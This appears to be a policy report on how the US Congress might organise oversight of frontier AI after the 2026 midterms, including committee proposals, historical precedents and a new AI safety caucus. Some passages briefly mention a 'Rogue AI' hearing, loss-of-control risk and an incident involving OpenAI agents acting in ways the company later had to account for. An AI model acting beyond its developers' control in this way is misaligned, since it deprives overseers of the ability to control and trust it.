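From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, so they will decide which bills committees take up and which reach the floor. This removes one obstacle, Republican control of the agenda, which had little to do with the content of any bill. In September, when dozens of members were calling for urgent action, the House had only four working days left before the election. Speaker Johnson planned a vote on a narrow data-centre bill and gave no sign of wanting a broader AI law.

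The new majority includes people with firm plans. Wiener wants federal safety standards, independent verification and fines for violations. Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable successors. In the House, more than two dozen members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran co-chairs with two Democrats. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly when AI systems fail, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies.

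The election may also have increased the concessions needed to pass federal preemption of state AI laws. Democrats took full control of six more states and will hold 30 governorships. If those states pass strict AI laws, companies will be more eager for a single national standard and may accept tougher federal rules to get one. But Democratic governors will also have more state laws to defend, and they will expect their party in Congress to protect those laws.

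Voters sent Congress a less clear message about frontier AI than some supporters of regulation claim. The election was a referendum on Trump, and the economy was a major influence, according to CBS News (2026). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one. Voters approved 40 of 41 state and local measures to restrict data centres.

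Researchers writing in The Conversation found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democrats for Congress, even after allowing for party and ideology. That gives Democrats a reason to act on AI, but they could satisfy many of these voters with a law on electricity prices. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that includes protections for electricity customers against the costs of data centres. No frontier safety bill has had nearly as much support.

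Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress. She points to greater public interest and pressure from state laws. But Democrats will need Republican partners, and some of those who worked with them on technology are leaving. Jon Husted, who wrote a chatbot-safety bill with Andy Kim, lost his seat in Ohio, partly because of his support for data-centre tax breaks. Thom Tillis is retiring. Ending debate in the Senate will take four Republican votes, which will have to come from a smaller group of senators, most of whom have never sponsored a bill on frontier AI.

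## Should AI have its own committee in Congress?

Frontier AI bills have to go through committees, but no committee in either chamber has AI as its main subject. In late 2026 several Democrats proposed creating one. A new committee would probably be useful for investigating AI companies and keeping expert staff together. It would do less to help pass bills unless it could send them to the floor itself, and the leaders of existing committees have strong reasons to oppose giving it that power.

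### Which committees deal with AI now

Each committee deals with AI through a subject it already covered. Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs oversee export controls, which is why both questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about chips reaching China. The Judiciary committees handle liability and criminal law, and the Homeland Security committees handle cyberattacks. The leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee base their interest in data centres on the committee's responsibility for energy, telecommunications, health care and the environment, according to its *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts*. The House Science Committee oversees federal research agencies. Zoe Lofgren, the California Democrat who is about to lead it, names AI as one of her three legislative priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make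 Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

So one incident can fall under several committees. Members could treat the Hugging Face incident as a cyberattack, a question of liability or a failure of testing. Subcommittees of two Senate committees took it up within about two months, and Hawley and Blumenthal sent OpenAI separate letters. The Nvidia investigation has a similar problem. Jim Himes's Intelligence Committee missed the House interview with Huang, and he has promised to pursue the matter "next year and beyond", according to Hendrix and Jackson. Nvidia's executives may therefore have to answer many of the same questions again.

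Dividing AI oversight among committees also scatters the staff who understand it. If five committees each employ two people who understand how companies test AI models, none has enough to study the logs of a large incident. A single committee could assign all ten to the job.

Members also write overlapping bills. Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models, while the FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to the Commerce Secretary. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, has been working on a third approach that would require developers to test their models with government experts. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, has shown interest in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. A single committee could compare the three and choose among them.

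But a single committee could easily take on too many subjects. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI. Angst and fears of 'destruction'* (2026) describes a roundtable on AI that a House Oversight subcommittee held in April 2026. Members asked about federal workers' use of chatbots, pornographic images of real people, the war with Iran and energy use. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". A committee on all of AI would regularly face the same range of subjects. One limited to frontier AI would have a better chance of learning its subject well.

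Having several committees handle AI also gives members more than one way to raise a problem. Hawley held the "Rogue AI" hearing through a subcommittee on disaster management. If only one committee could take up AI and its chair had no interest in loss of control, the hearing might not have happened.

Bills also get stuck outside committees. In September, ten House members from both parties pointed out that committees had already reported dozens of bipartisan AI bills, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. Those bills next need a floor vote, which a new committee would not control.

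### The proposals of late 2026

Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders on 9 September for a bipartisan select committee that would start work in the next Congress. A chamber creates a select committee for a single subject, often temporarily. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request on 24 September. He wanted the committee to hold hearings, recommend policies and coordinate the Senate's work on AI, and wrote that it would "complement, not displace" existing committees, as Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*.

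Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane". He thought task forces and caucuses had helped members learn, but that only a lasting institution could build expertise, keep up oversight and produce bipartisan legislation. He also cautioned Congress against assuming that every warning about AI would come true. But he did not specify who would sit on the committee or what its jurisdiction would be, so it is hard to tell how it would produce legislation.

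John Hickenlooper of Colorado used the contest for Senate majority leader to press the idea. On 19 November, before endorsing either candidate, he wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland to suggest a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Like Luján, he wanted it to complement other committees, but he did not call it bipartisan and said it would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". That may appeal to Democratic senators, but it gives Republicans a reason to vote against the committee.

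Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee of senators and representatives. It would hear from a range of experts and develop legislation, while existing committees kept their oversight of the AI industry, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). He also wanted to revive OTA. A joint committee could have an advantage over Hickenlooper's version because members of both chambers, which have to pass identical text, could settle their differences early, but the Senate could not create one alone.

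### What powers would a new committee have?

A panel that cannot report bills to the floor can still investigate, publish findings and draft a bill, but it must persuade another committee to take up the draft. The table compares the main options.

| Type of body | Who belongs | Can it issue subpoenas? | Can it report bills? | How to create it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate select committee | Senators | If the Senate allows it | If the Senate allows it, as it does for the Intelligence Committee | A Senate resolution, which opponents can filibuster |
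| House select committee | Representatives | If the House allows it | If the House allows it, which it usually does not | A majority vote in the House |
| Joint committee | Members of both chambers | If both chambers allow it | Rarely | Agreement between the chambers |
| Task force | Members chosen by party leaders | No | No | A decision by the leaders |
| Caucus | Members who choose to join | No | No | Members organise it themselves |

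Neither Luján nor Hickenlooper asked for the power to report bills, and both promised to leave existing committees in place. Their proposals would therefore most likely create a committee that investigates and advises. With subpoena power, it could still do much that Hawley's subcommittee could not do in one afternoon. For example, its staff could spend months finding out when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing, and question Altman after reading the company's documents.

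Democrats can create a House committee on AI without Republican votes. They are likely to decide whether to do so in the rules the House adopts when it convenes in January, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). In the Senate, they would probably need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, as they would for a bill.

### Why committee leaders object

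Cruz told reporters that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV. Neither Luján nor Hickenlooper proposed that, but Cruz has some reason to worry. A committee that starts by coordinating the others may later ask for power over bills, and its members will have a good argument for it if they know the subject best. Cruz also said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

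Some Democrats were cautious too. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is about to become chair of the Finance Committee, wanted "to see the specifics", including which subjects the committee would cover. Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the committee on health, education and labour, did not immediately endorse the idea, although he is among the senators most worried about AI. Both would have to share some of their new power to set a committee's agenda.

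Democratic Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Bill Foster of Illinois discussed a select committee with Hakeem Jeffries in early September. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled it out by October. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the select committee to protect their jurisdictions.

Republicans had the same argument when they controlled the House. In February 2025 Jay Obernolte wanted a select committee on AI, but he told Axios (2025) that other committees resisted because they thought he wanted to "steal their jurisdiction". He said he didn't mind if the House sent its bills to two or three of those committees, as long as one group started the work. The House did not create the committee. The similar reaction from both parties suggests that committees resist mainly to keep their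 power, and that a Democratic majority won't change this.

Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December, defeating Van Hollen, who supported the joint committee. Schumer has not said whether he supports it. His spokesperson said Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs, which suggests he may prefer to work through them. On 4 December the Associated Press reported that lawmakers still hadn't decided whether to create a new Senate committee.

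### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In 1946, the year after the first atomic bombs, Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nearly everything supporters of an AI committee could want. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the government's nuclear programme, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

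Unlike most joint committees, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could report bills, and it could send the same bill to both chambers. Its members often served for many years and had a specialist staff. They could also see secrets that most of their colleagues could not, so the rest of Congress tended to defer to them on nuclear questions.

The committee's members also became some of the strongest supporters of nuclear power. They helped write the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited total compensation for a nuclear accident to $560 million, with the government covering $500 million. The limit encouraged private companies to build reactors, but it could have left victims of a very large accident without full compensation. By the 1970s critics were accusing the committee of promoting the industry it was supposed to oversee. In 1977 the House took away the committee's power over bills,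 and Congress abolished it later that year.

An AI committee could become too close to the industry it oversees. Members with AI companies in their districts might be the most eager to join, and the committee would depend on those companies for information about unreleased models. If it also controlled all AI bills, it could decide how much a company owes after an accident, and no other committee would check its work. This is a good reason to leave liability with the Judiciary committees, even if a new committee takes over testing and incident reports.

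The nuclear committee also had a source of information that an AI committee would lack. In 1946 the government owned the country's nuclear materials and weapons, so Congress could require a federal agency to keep it informed. Private companies develop frontier AI, and no federal law requires them to report incidents. A reporting requirement would help whichever committee received the reports, and may be more useful to Congress than a new committee.

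### The House committee on China

The China committee is an investigative panel that cannot report bills, but it can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and recommend policies. The House created it in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65, with most Democrats in favour.

In March 2024 the select committee's chair and ranking member introduced a bill to ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50–0 two days later, and the House passed it the following week. A revised version became law in April. The select committee had built the case and found supporters in both parties, but Energy and Commerce, a standing committee, had the formal power to advance the bill.

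This is encouraging for a select committee on AI, but TikTok was an easier subject. Members of both parties already distrusted China's government, and the bill's main target was one foreign-owned company. Frontier AI companies are American, have strong defenders in Congress and disagree about which rules they want. The committee also had no control over the law's enforcement, which President Trump repeatedly postponed in 2025.

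A select committee on AI could improve its chances by including members of the Commerce, Judiciary and Homeland Security committees. Each of those committees would then have somebody who already understood the select committee's draft bill when it was finished. The Senate could also set a deadline for those committees to consider the draft, which would leave them their jurisdiction but make it harder for them to ignore the new committee.

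### The House task force of 2024

The House Bipartisan Task Force on AI had less power than the China committee. Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries set it up in February 2024 with 12 members from each party, with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair. That December, the task force published a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations on subjects such as privacy, health care, energy and national security.

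The members wanted Congress to proceed step by step and let existing agencies regulate AI in the fields they already knew. None of the report's 15 main chapters dealt specifically with loss of control. The report therefore shows that two parties can agree on a long document about AI while leaving out much of what witnesses have warned Congress about since 2023.

The report also came out less than three weeks before that Congress ended, too late for committees to act on it, and its recommendations did not bind the next Congress. On state AI laws, for instance, the task force wanted a study of existing rules, but in May 2025 the House passed the ten-year moratorium without waiting for one.

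Johnson then refused to reconvene the task force, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats' AI panel's conflicts*. In December 2025 Jeffries launched a Democrats-only commission (Office of Representative Zoe Lofgren, 2025) and gave former task force members important roles. Critics objected to some of the appointments, including that of Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, a former Microsoft executive who owned millions of dollars of the company's shares. Gottheimer has said that an independent manager controls his investments. A bipartisan body that depends on two party leaders' goodwill can evidently become a one-party body within a year.

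The task force may have had more influence through its members than through its report. Obernolte later wrote the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan. Lieu and Foster, another former member, asked Jeffries for a select committee. All three former members had technical backgrounds, so they might have done this anyway, but the task force gave them nearly a year to work on AI with members of the other party.

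A temporary body can at least report earlier. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* describes a proposal by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds for a commission on AI's economic effects. Its final recommendations would be due within 13 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, Congress would have the report by February 2028, with about 11 months left in its term to act on it. Ten members of Congress would select the other commissioners, and under the bill's formula Democrats would choose six of those ten in 2027. The commission could only recommend laws, and it would focus mainly on jobs.

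### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

While the leaders were still considering a committee, some House members formed a group that did not need their approval. Two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November 2026. The wire story that WFTV carried wrongly attributed it to "three Democrats". *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Representative George Whitesides, 2026) identifies Moran as a Republican and a co-chair.

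Eight of the AI safety caucus's 29 founding members are Republicans, including one co-chair (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The members include Obernolte and Trahan, who disagree over state laws, and Greg Casar of Texas, who wants to ban superintelligence. They may find it easier to agree on what happened in an incident than on a bill.

The caucus plans to bring together AI developers, technical experts and government officials after a serious incident to brief members and staff, then identify possible responses. It also plans to put congressional offices in touch with experts and give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute. In July 2026, such a group could have arranged a briefing on the Hugging Face incident within days, two months before the first Senate hearing devoted to it.

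But a caucus is a voluntary association that cannot issue a subpoena, put a witness under oath or report a bill. OpenAI could decline its invitation or send someone who knew very little. The false-statements law would probably not apply to a caucus meeting, as with Sanders's private briefing.

Some of the caucus's members can make up for this through their committee positions. Lofgren will soon lead the Science Committee, and Himes is the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. If a company avoided the caucus's questions, they could ask their committees to investigate. The caucus would work best if its members agreed in advance which committee would take over, so that a company could not gain time while chairs argued about jurisdiction.
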